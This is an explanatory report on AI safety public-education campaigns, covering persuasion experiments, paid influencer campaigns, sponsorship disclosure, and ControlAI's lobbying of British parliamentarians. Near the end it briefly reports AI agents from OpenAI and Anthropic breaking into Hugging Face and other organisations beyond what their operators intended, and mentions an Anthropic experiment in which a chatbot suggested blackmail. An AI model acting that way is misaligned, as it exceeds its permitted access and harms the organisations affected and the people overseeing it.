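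7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The campaign therefore needs about 1,560 people in each group, or 3,120 in all. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each online participant in a three-minute study. At the same rate per minute, a 12-minute study with 3,120 people would cost about $20,000, an eighth of what AI in Context spent on its first video. Detecting a rise half as large, 2.5 points, would take about 6,260 people per group and roughly quadruple the cost. With only 100 people per group, a study could reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points or more, much larger than most changes researchers have found so far.

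The campaign can find out whether the effect lasts by asking both groups the same questions a month later. If 70% of people answer again, each group has to start with about 2,230 people to finish with 1,560. The campaign should also check that similar numbers return from both groups. If the video annoyed people who disagreed with it and they ignored the second survey, support among viewers would look higher than it is.

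A campaign can estimate how many viewers act on a video by using a tracked link, which is a web address used in only that video. It might find, for example, that 100,000 views led to 3,000 clicks, and that 600 people then sent 1,800 messages. This count leaves out viewers who search for the messaging tool later instead of clicking the link, and it includes people who would have written anyway.

The campaign can also use those clicks to test, at almost no cost, whether visitors are more likely to act when a page makes one request or several. It randomly sends half the visitors to each version. If 20% of visitors to one page send an email and 25% of visitors to the other do, about 1,090 visitors per page would be enough to detect the difference, so the 3,000 clicks in the example would be sufficient.

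### Attempts to measure learning

In *The Race to Superintelligence*, Percy proposed a short science-fiction film, based on AI 2027, that would measure viewers' reactions as they watched. Viewers would click on the screen to choose whether humanity should "win the race" or "slow down". One choice would lead to destruction and the other to a better but still risky future. Viewers would then make a final decision about what humanity should do now and get a list of resources that matches it.

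Percy expected 880 "conscious AI safety decisions" for every 1,000 people who started watching, with 500 at the first choice and 380 at the second. At most 500 people would make these decisions, most of them twice, so the total has the same problem as the count of ControlAI's messages. The estimate is based on typical YouTube retention figures, so it also assumes that everyone still watching will click. A choice made just after seeing humanity destroyed also reflects the film's ending more than what the viewer has learned.

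The proposal's research plan was better. Percy wanted to show the interactive film to 100 people and an ordinary version to another 100, and test their knowledge and attitudes beforehand, immediately afterwards and six months later. He had already made Lifesaver, an interactive film that teaches people to restart a heart, and he reports that after six months its users performed 29% better than people who had taken face-to-face training. A test with 100 people per group would have missed any modest difference between the two AI films, but it would have provided rare evidence of what viewers remember after six months. Percy asked for $24,375, including $2,500 for research and testing. By February 2026, he had raised nothing and Manifund had marked the project "Not funded".

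A Berkeley undergraduate similarly tried to measure more than views, and asked for $14,800 to hold eight watch parties of ten people each. The student planned to observe how well people understood AI safety videos and whether they wanted to know more, then use the results to improve the QAVM formula. A study of eighty people without a comparison group can't show what a video taught them, but it can show which parts confuse people so that a creator can fix them before release.

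Hou and colleagues did test comprehension in their much larger experiment on human-like language, but mainly to exclude people who had not understood the articles. An educator would most want to know about those people.

The study closest to the design that AI safety educators need is on a neighbouring subject, AI and the economy. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment that ran from June 16 to 27, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions and independently varied two other features, making 12 combinations in all. Researchers can therefore test the videos and the other features with the same participants. They asked what people expected and which policies they favoured, and recorded whether they opted in to improving their skills.

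An AI safety campaign could copy this design and offer everyone an email tool instead, including the people who watched an unrelated video. The difference between the groups would show how many people wrote because of what they had learned, rather than because they had the tool. Few people write letters, so the study would have to be large. If 1% of the comparison group and 2% of those who saw the AI safety video wrote, the study would need about 2,310 people in each group to detect the difference.

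## Can the teaching be trusted when it is paid for and meant to persuade?

In September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes science videos on YouTube, released a video about refusing to be paid to warn of extinction from AI. Viewers can respect such a refusal without learning much about the offer. A sponsor might want a 30-second mention, suggest the subject, or insist on approving the script. A creator's account of a refused offer also gives only one side, so the written terms would be better evidence.

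Some funders of AI safety videos say publicly what they want. In *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute says it looks for creators who already have a following and are interested in raising awareness of AI risk, and it suggests subjects such as loss of control, misaligned goals and the concentration of power in big technology companies. A funder has little need to dictate a script if it chooses people who already agree with it.

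One project raising money on Manifund works more like an advertising agency. It looks for creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers, gives them briefs, checks the quality of their posts and tracks how well the posts do. It distributes topics from partners that include the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI. The posts can be harmless. For example, one that the project lists explains that bias in AI doesn't necessarily come from biased data. But unless the creator says so, a viewer can't tell that the topic came from a campaign group.

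Hank Green still leans towards thinking extinction is unlikely despite his deal with ControlAI, which shows that a sponsor doesn't always buy an opinion. In a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But those interviews are on his personal channel, while the sponsored episode ran on SciShow, so many people will have seen only one side.

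### What the industry's allies pay for

Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the American AI industry, has paid creators too. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises WIRED's reporting on the campaign, which drew on an employee of the marketing agency SM4 and several creators who had received offers. In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled her April 1 post as an advertisement but didn't name the advertiser. The Insider later found that the post had been changed to mention a partnership with Build American AI.

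The second phase was about China. Agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video and supplied a sample script. In it, the creator says she has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and that if it succeeds, it might get her data and her children's and take American jobs. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the agencies encouraged creators to make these points while cooking or looking after children. Some creators declined because they didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

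It is less clear who paid for this. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traces $500,000 of its income to Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised at least $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife. OpenAI told WIRED it had given neither group any money or other support. Both statements can be true because Brockman's donations are his own, but a viewer may not care much about the difference between OpenAI's money and its president's.

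Build American AI also claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, or about $1 per supporter if the advertisements recruited all of them. Some of those advertisements said that Congress "must act now", which supporters of strict rules could agree with. The template letter on the group's website, however, asks lawmakers to remove unnecessary regulations.

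### The 80 influencers

In November 2026, Philip Dowdell described a larger and more secretive operation in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* He noticed that many influencers on X were sharing shortened links that passed through the same address, mycreator.studio, before reaching an article. The address included a code for the creator and the campaign. Dowdell found more than 8,000 such posts, most of them unrelated to AI. He also found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, whose articles mostly attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on chips and China.

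Dowdell attributes the campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company that, according to earlier reporting by WIRED, pays creators for each click or action. Urban Legend declined to comment. The evidence for the different parts of the story varies a good deal:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Influencers shared tracked links to articles about AI | The posts themselves | Documented |
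| Urban Legend ran the tracking | Many links carry a tag with its name, and its older links took the same route | A strong inference |
| More than 80 influencers received money | Urban Legend's terms promise fees, and one influencer advertised the scheme | Probable; Model Republic writes "likely" |
| Build American AI was a client | One post labelled as an advertisement mentioned it by name | Good for that campaign only |
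| Nvidia paid for the campaigns that helped it | It stood to gain | Not shown |

Because the fees depend on clicks or other actions, an influencer whose link nobody followed might have earned nothing. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) also reports no conclusive link to Nvidia. Some retellings were less cautious. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* drops the "likely" from its headline and suggests that all of the 80-odd influencers promoted chip exports, though only some of the campaigns were about exports.

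Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it had a motive to find this. But it put its data online for others to check, and it mentions that three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line. A conservative outlet, the Daily Caller News Foundation, separately noticed near-identical posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip exports. Seven accounts claimed the bill "strips Trump" of authority. Similar wording is weaker evidence than a tracking code, since people on X also copy each other without being paid.

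Paid posting has also reached local disputes. *Manufactured consent* (Siewert, 2026) reports that Charles Rathmann, a software analyst in Wisconsin, said a public relations consultant had offered him work promoting a $15 billion data centre for OpenAI. The work required a nondisclosure agreement, and he refused it partly because the posts would not be labelled as paid. Wisconsin Watch saw a document requiring applicants to keep the project confidential, but the story does not identify who was ultimately paying.

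Both sides are spending money, but some of the spending is more open than the rest. ControlAI and Green both talk openly about their deal. Strahle's followers at first had no way to learn who was behind her post, and most of the influencers in Dowdell's data gave no sign of being paid. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the large sums going to the two camps have polarised the field, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against, when its effects on civil rights need more attention.

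### What a sponsorship label does

American disclosure law leaves a gap for this kind of material. Under the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, anyone paid to promote a product should clearly disclose the connection. The guides cover commerce, so they probably don't apply to paid opinions about AI policy. Federal election rules require sponsors to identify themselves on many online advertisements about candidates, but they don't require influencers to tell followers that a campaign paid for a post. A video about AI that mentions no candidate is even further outside these rules.

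Platforms' own rules may have little effect. TikTok bans paid political posts, but NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting in which 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment.

A bare "ad" label is also less informative on a political message than on a shoe advertisement, where viewers can see who makes the shoes. Strahle's followers could see that somebody had paid for her praise of American innovation, but not whether it was a chip company, a government or a charity.

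Campaigners have a reason to dislike sponsorship labels, because the labels make messages less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled experiments on commercial sponsorship. People who saw a disclosure were more likely to recognise an attempt to persuade them, resisted it more, and thought less of the brand and the source. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that political advertisements from unknown groups worked better than those from candidates, and that information about the groups' donors reduced this advantage. Funders therefore have an incentive to spend through groups that have pleasant names and don't disclose their donors.

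Disclosing an incentive can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins they had seen only from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a value, and some of them earned more if the guess was high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The advisers apparently felt free to exaggerate once people had been warned, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

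None of these experiments was about AI risk, so they can't show how much a safety video would lose by naming its sponsor. They do suggest that viewers should expect at least a sponsorship label, but a creator who says "ControlAI sponsored this video" still has to get the facts right.

### Forecasts without their caveats

The first common criticism of the material is that it presents contested forecasts as settled. Critics said AI in Context's video about AI 2027 did this by leaving out caveats. The scenario's website has supporting forecasts and an alternate branch, which someone who only watches the video may never see.

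The usual defence, that public communication involves trade-offs and nobody would watch a list of probability ranges, has some merit, but the trade-off is often smaller than it sounds. A narrator can say in ten seconds that the story is one possibility among many and that plenty of experts expect slower progress. That is half of one percent of a 34-minute video. The title, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, is more careful than the story, because it could be true whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2047.

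Other videos have been worse. One treated a chatbot's estimate as evidence, reporting that it gave a 40 to 50% chance of extinction. When asked to be completely honest and blunt, the chatbot gave humanity a 30 to 40% chance of survival, or a 60 to 70% chance of extinction. Changing the wording of the question moved the estimate by about 20 points, so it is no use as a forecast. A forum user who complained about the video said the people praising it would have criticized an equally slanted video arguing the opposite. Before filming, campaigners could ask themselves whether they would criticize an equally slanted script that argued against them.

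Some critics think even a balanced film can mislead. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects that *The AI Doc* put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction. False balance is a real fault when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, as with vaccines and autism, but that doesn't seem to be the case here. The median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is far below Yudkowsky's, but it is also far from a consensus that the danger is imaginary. Yudkowsky did write the fan fiction, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than twenty years.

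Her criticism does point to a problem film-makers can fix. When a film gives each expert the same amount of screen time, viewers can't tell how many others agree with each of them. The film could tell them by including the survey figures, which would take only one sentence.

### Hopelessness and fatigue

Another objection is that the warnings leave people feeling helpless. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could end humanity, Fortune (2026) complained that he hadn't told the public what to do. He mainly urged other researchers to think about what they were helping to build. The advice to call legislators came from people on social media.

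Some safety communicators share the worry. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argued in February 2025 that telling people the situation is "totally hopeless" is almost as bad as spreading the idea she was criticising, according to the list of her posts in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026). Hopelessness also works against a campaign's purpose, since people who believe nothing can be done have no reason to write to their representatives.

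The evidence so far doesn't show that fear paralyses people. In the Oxford experiment, the fearful article raised support for a pause the most. The polls don't suggest fatigue either, since the share of Americans who ranked AI among their top five issues tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. But the experiment measured reactions within minutes, and the polls cover a period when the subject was still fairly new to most people. Fatigue would take longer to appear, and a year or two of warnings with no visible result would be a much harder test of whether people stay engaged.

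Opponents also warn that this teaching could provoke violence as well as apathy. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the alleged attacker's name was on a Substack account that had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One case isn't enough to establish that a book caused an attack, and Lehane works for a company the book criticises. Still, educators who frighten an audience of millions should expect a few viewers to be desperate, and can easily give them something lawful and useful to do.

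### Do the warnings serve large AI companies?

Large companies can benefit from regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford. If a law required safety tests that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $10 million would have to close. Companies can also benefit from warning that their product might destroy the world, because the warning makes the product sound impressive.

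AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group concerned with automated decisions, argues that ideas about superintelligence attract outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. A blogger known as fromjason calls the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction a lobbying tool, and thinks the group's aims conveniently resemble those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* gives a more modest purpose, to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Its single sentence doesn't mention any policy, so support for the blogger's charge would have to come from what the group lobbies for.

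David Sacks, the investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made almost the opposite accusation in Fortune (2025). He blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaire donors. Polls count against his claim, because about as many Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity in May 2023 as in October 2026, and most of the advertising ran between those dates. AlgorithmWatch says the warnings serve the industry and Sacks says the same warnings sabotage it, which can both be true only if the industry is divided.

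The AI industry is divided over regulation. Brockman and Andreessen fund a committee that opposes most of it, while Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules and, as Transformer points out, presents itself as a fight against "Big Tech". In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. Their opposition would be hard to explain if they had planned the warnings about AI to win themselves a favourable law.

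The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt that AI companies talk about extinction as marketing. He says they discourage staff from talking about it, mostly through cultural pressure, and that worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. Companies using extinction as marketing would presumably encourage their staff to talk about it. His argument is weaker now that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A company might also want its chief executive to warn about AI in general while its engineers stay quiet about its own models.

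The charge is strongest against Anthropic, because it pays for campaigning and the safety movement's two best-known donors were early investors in it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote AI 2027, denies that safety advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies. But The Philadelphia Inquirer also quotes him warning of a "real risk" that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies badly.

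That suggests judging a campaign by what it asks for. A ban on superintelligence would cost the leading companies more than anyone else, while expensive licences for every developer would probably help them. A rule can also exempt small firms, as California's SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Lessons from the companies themselves

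AI companies also teach the public directly. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put $23 million into an academy, run with the American Federation of Teachers, that trains teachers to use AI. Such training can be accurate and useful, but it is likely to treat the central question of the safety debate, whether anyone should build more powerful systems, as settled.

The tobacco industry is a discouraging precedent. Philip Morris ran a campaign for young people called "Think. Don't Smoke" while an independent foundation ran "truth", which attacked the industry's conduct. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), a survey of young Americans, found that those who had seen the "truth" advertisements had stronger anti-tobacco attitudes. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally didn't, and were more open to smoking. The survey can't prove that the advertisements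 caused the difference, and AI, unlike cigarettes, has legitimate uses. Still, a company that teaches people about its own product can leave out its own conduct.

Independent educators can't simply avoid company material, because much of their evidence comes from it. At the Berkeley event for creators in early 2026, panellists recommended looking for video ideas in research papers by the companies they want regulated. A result is more believable when it embarrasses its publisher, as with Anthropic's experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail. But the company chose which experiments to run and which to publish, so viewers should want to know whether anyone outside the company has repeated them.

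### How to check who is speaking

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which Fortune took as a sign that he meant what he said. Few educators can offer proof that expensive, but any of them can tell the audience who paid and what the payment bought. A good disclosure might read:

> ControlAI paid $40,000 for this video and suggested the subject. It read the script and asked for two changes. We made one, which corrected a date, and refused the other. It had no right to stop us publishing.

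The example is invented, and each sentence in it gives information that "sponsored by ControlAI" leaves out. A nonprofit should also name its own large donors, since its name alone may not show who funds it. The disclosure belongs in the video itself, near the claims it affects. The Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried is a good model because it mentions the Post's content partnership with OpenAI in the same paragraph as the comments by OpenAI's Lehane.

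Videos are harder to correct than web pages because creators can't replace a sentence after publishing. A dated list of errors in the description helps new viewers, and mentioning the errors in the next video reaches some of the earlier ones. A creator who has made forecasts for three years and lists no mistakes probably hasn't looked for them.

A creator who describes an opposing view can ask a named critic who holds it to read the passage, then report whether the critic thought it fair. Greg Kestin did something similar at Harvard when he collected objections from colleagues before questioning Soares.

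These checks catch hidden sponsors more reliably than exaggerations. Even without a sponsor, Drew Spartz had a reason to change "blackmail" to "murder" in a title, because the video could attract a large audience on YouTube, where it got 10 million views. Viewers who find that nobody paid for a video should still look up the paper it cites.

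## Does public opinion change what lawmakers do?

Lawmakers often follow large changes in public opinion, and experiments show that a couple of dozen calls from constituents can change votes on a little-known bill. AI safety is a harder case. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had backed a British campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but the government's account of its AI policy that September still listed no bill to introduce them.

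### Does policy follow opinion?

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined whether policy moved in the same direction as American opinion within about a year of changes in opinion between 1935 and 1979. Of the 357 significant changes they found, policy moved with opinion in 153 and against it in 78, and in nearly all the others it did not change. Policy therefore moved with opinion in 43% of all cases and in 66% of those where it changed, compared with the 50% expected if it had moved at random. Policy matched opinion most closely when the change in opinion was large and lasting and people cared about the issue.

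A match between public opinion and policy doesn't prove that opinion caused the policy. Politicians can persuade the public, or an event can change both. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against assuming that American government is responsive in general. Later research found that policy agreed with the majority in 63% of cases between 1960 and 1979 and only 55% between 1980 and 1991.

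Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page asked whose opinion counts. Their 2014 study used a database of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, as The Journalist's Resource describes. For each question they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of Americans, who stood in for the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side. They then fitted an equation to predict whether the government adopted the policy:

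adoption = b₀ + b₁ × average citizens + b₂ × economic elite + b₃ × interest groups + error

Gilens and Page found that average citizens' support, taken alone, predicted policy adoption well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the support of economic elites and interest groups to the equation, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, nearly zero, while elites had 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. On this reading, ordinary people get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

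Bashir (2015) replied that the method tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. They and the elite agree on most questions, which leaves little data for separating the influence of the two groups. When they disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the elite did. The equation also explains only about 7% of the variation in whether policies pass. Bashir's reply makes it hard to defend the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but it doesn't show that a large majority is enough to get a policy passed.

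### What happens when legislators hear from the public

Experiments avoid the problem of an outside event moving both opinion and policy, because researchers choose at random which legislators hear from the public. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in the summer of 2008 about the governor's spending proposals, about 150 in each of the state's 70 House districts. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted, apparently because many had not known their constituents' views.

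A reanalysis estimated that the effect was almost twice as large, on the theory that legislators had shared the poll results with like-minded colleagues. Coppock withdrew that claim in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error, but the original result still stands. It matters to educators because a poll was enough to influence legislators if it covered their own district, even though nobody in the experiment wrote a letter or joined a campaign.

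In a 2009 study, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University tested whether emailing legislators affects their votes. According to Magee's summary in *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition's supporters emailed only a randomly chosen group of legislators, and the emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. Magee gives the total as 120 legislators, which can't be the whole legislature, since New Hampshire has 424. In a conclusion reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan called the effect substantial and thought that phone calls might work better still.

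In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested how phone calls from constituents affected Michigan's 148 state legislators during a campaign for an anti-bullying law. A consulting firm called voters, read them a short script about a boy who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, explained what the bill would do, and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. Getting any calls raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points, and a target of 65 calls had no more effect than a target of 22.

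The Michigan experiment comes closest to testing the whole path from teaching the public to changing a legislator's vote, since voters learned about the bill and agreed to act within the same minute. But Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, whereas the media had given bullying laws little attention and the parties had not taken clear positions on them.

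That caution is compatible with Page and Shapiro's finding of a stronger link on issues people care about, because they measured the influence of public opinion as a whole, not of individual calls. When an issue is salient, a legislator has more reason to fear voters as a whole, but also hears from the parties, the press and lobbyists, so one more call adds little. AI was less salient in 2024 than in the autumn of 2026, and so closer to the bullying bill. Email also now takes so little effort to generate that a full inbox no longer shows how much the senders care.

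### What organised groups add

Campaign donors get more access to policymakers. Magee describes an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in which a campaign group emailed 191 congressional offices to ask for a meeting. The group randomly chose whether each email described the attendees as local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors.

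Groups with little money can make up for some of this with time. In a trial across 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers trying to stop alcohol sales to young people held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents. Bars and shops became less willing to serve young people, and the police and other local institutions changed their practices. Showing people a video is much quicker, but it doesn't create a group that continues to meet every month.

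Organised groups can also make a vote hurt lawmakers at the next election. New Hampshire's Senate defeated a smoke-free bill by 12 votes to 11, and at the next election voters replaced three of the senators who had opposed it with three who supported it. The Senate then passed a bill by 17 to 7. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law* credits the voters, whom the group's political arm had lobbied by post. But the new senators account for only three of the six extra votes. The other three must have come from senators who had missed the first vote or who changed their minds, perhaps after seeing what happened to their colleagues.

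### 125 British parliamentarians

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings were with new people, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures, so roughly a third of the signatories must have signed without a meeting.

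The statement cites warnings of extinction, describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, and calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) explains that the promise comes from the Labour Party's manifesto. A Labour MP who signed was therefore asking the government to do what the party had already promised voters. That is an easier request than a ban on superintelligence, which the statement doesn't mention.

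Two debates in the House of Lords followed. On March 18, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled amendment NC12 to a government cyber security bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure, and required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* later reported that the government had rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

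lgonza's post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Its two authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they took their data on ControlAI from its own report and staff. They conclude that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any campaign in the set, with fewer resources. The yearly rates below are simple divisions of their totals.

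| Campaign | Who signed up | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 |
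| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
| Results UK, against poverty | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | – |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | – |

ControlAI gained 94 supporters a year, the second-highest rate among the parliamentary campaigns after the Big Ask, but this depends on counting members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of its supporters were MPs, or about 35 a year. Zero Hour signed up MPs at the same rate, with 192 in five and a half years, and the People's Pledge was more than twice as fast. MPs matter most because no government bill can pass without them. But the comparison was with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, all of which worked on issues that politicians already recognised. Matching Zero Hour's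 rate is a good result for three people who started with no contacts.

The Big Ask campaign got much further. MPs committed to less, since they only had to sign a parliamentary motion, but a climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the launch and became law two years later. The letters weren't the only reason, because the campaign also had a large coalition and began when rival parties were competing to look green.

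### Briefing lawmakers is not the same as educating the public

Constituents' emails account for at most about 8% of ControlAI's 125 signatures. Almost all the rest came from staff contacting politicians directly, which doesn't require the public to know about superintelligence. The British campaign is therefore evidence about briefing lawmakers, and public education has contributed very little to its results so far.

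Even the effect of the briefings is uncertain. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. Policy expertise from a lobbyist had no detectable effect on legislators' public positions, though the same expertise did have an effect when it came from a legislative staffer. ControlAI's figure of nearly one in two has no comparison group, and politicians who agree to discuss extinction with a stranger are probably more open to the idea than those who don't reply. Still, many who took the meetings signed a statement they had not signed before, so the meetings probably did more than the American experiments suggest.

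ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, while AI companies and their allies met ministers. In the five quarters to the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies they want to attract. But they also control most of the time for making laws in Britain, and 125 signatures from people who aren't ministers don't oblige them to act.

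ControlAI expects informing the public and briefing lawmakers to reinforce each other, so that informed governments act because the public demands it. To test this cheaply, it could advertise in a random half of the constituencies whose MPs it plans to brief next, before the meetings begin, and then compare how many MPs sign in each half.

### The summer's incidents

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the public and political agenda. John Kingdon, the political scientist who popularised the idea, argued that these events lead to new policy only when somebody has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found that its own models had got into three other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, reported an incident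 of its own.

British ministers had been moving away from an AI law. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that an AI bill looked very unlikely. A month later an MP asked about the timetable, and Narayan (2026), answering for the technology department in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the government doesn't speculate about future legislation. Peers were still calling for a bill in June (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). When the Lords asked again on July 16, days before OpenAI's disclosure, a minister spoke of a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

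The tone changed in September. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers about Hugging Face and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On September 7, Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, gave Parliament a long account of the incidents. He acknowledged that agents had taken serious actions their operators never intended, but his list of government actions included no bill on the most powerful systems (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

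The next day Sobel presented a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage Britain's security by overpowering or evading authorities such as the government and the armed forces. That covers the right danger, but a regulator would need to judge what a system could do before anyone had finished building it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower action on national security. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for November 13, though bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

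Ministers later promised further action, but not a law. On September 23 Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October the government said it was examining stronger legal protections and preparing for serious incidents with autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and plans to seek agreement on international guardrails through the G20 in 2027.

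The incidents are the obvious explanation for such a large change in four months. But Burnham had also replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, and a new leader can drop an old position without embarrassment. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham attributes his view of the danger to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that a cyberattack using AI tools had also just disrupted the government department that pays benefits. None of these explanations involves the British public, although politicians may prefer to credit experts even when polls have also influenced them.

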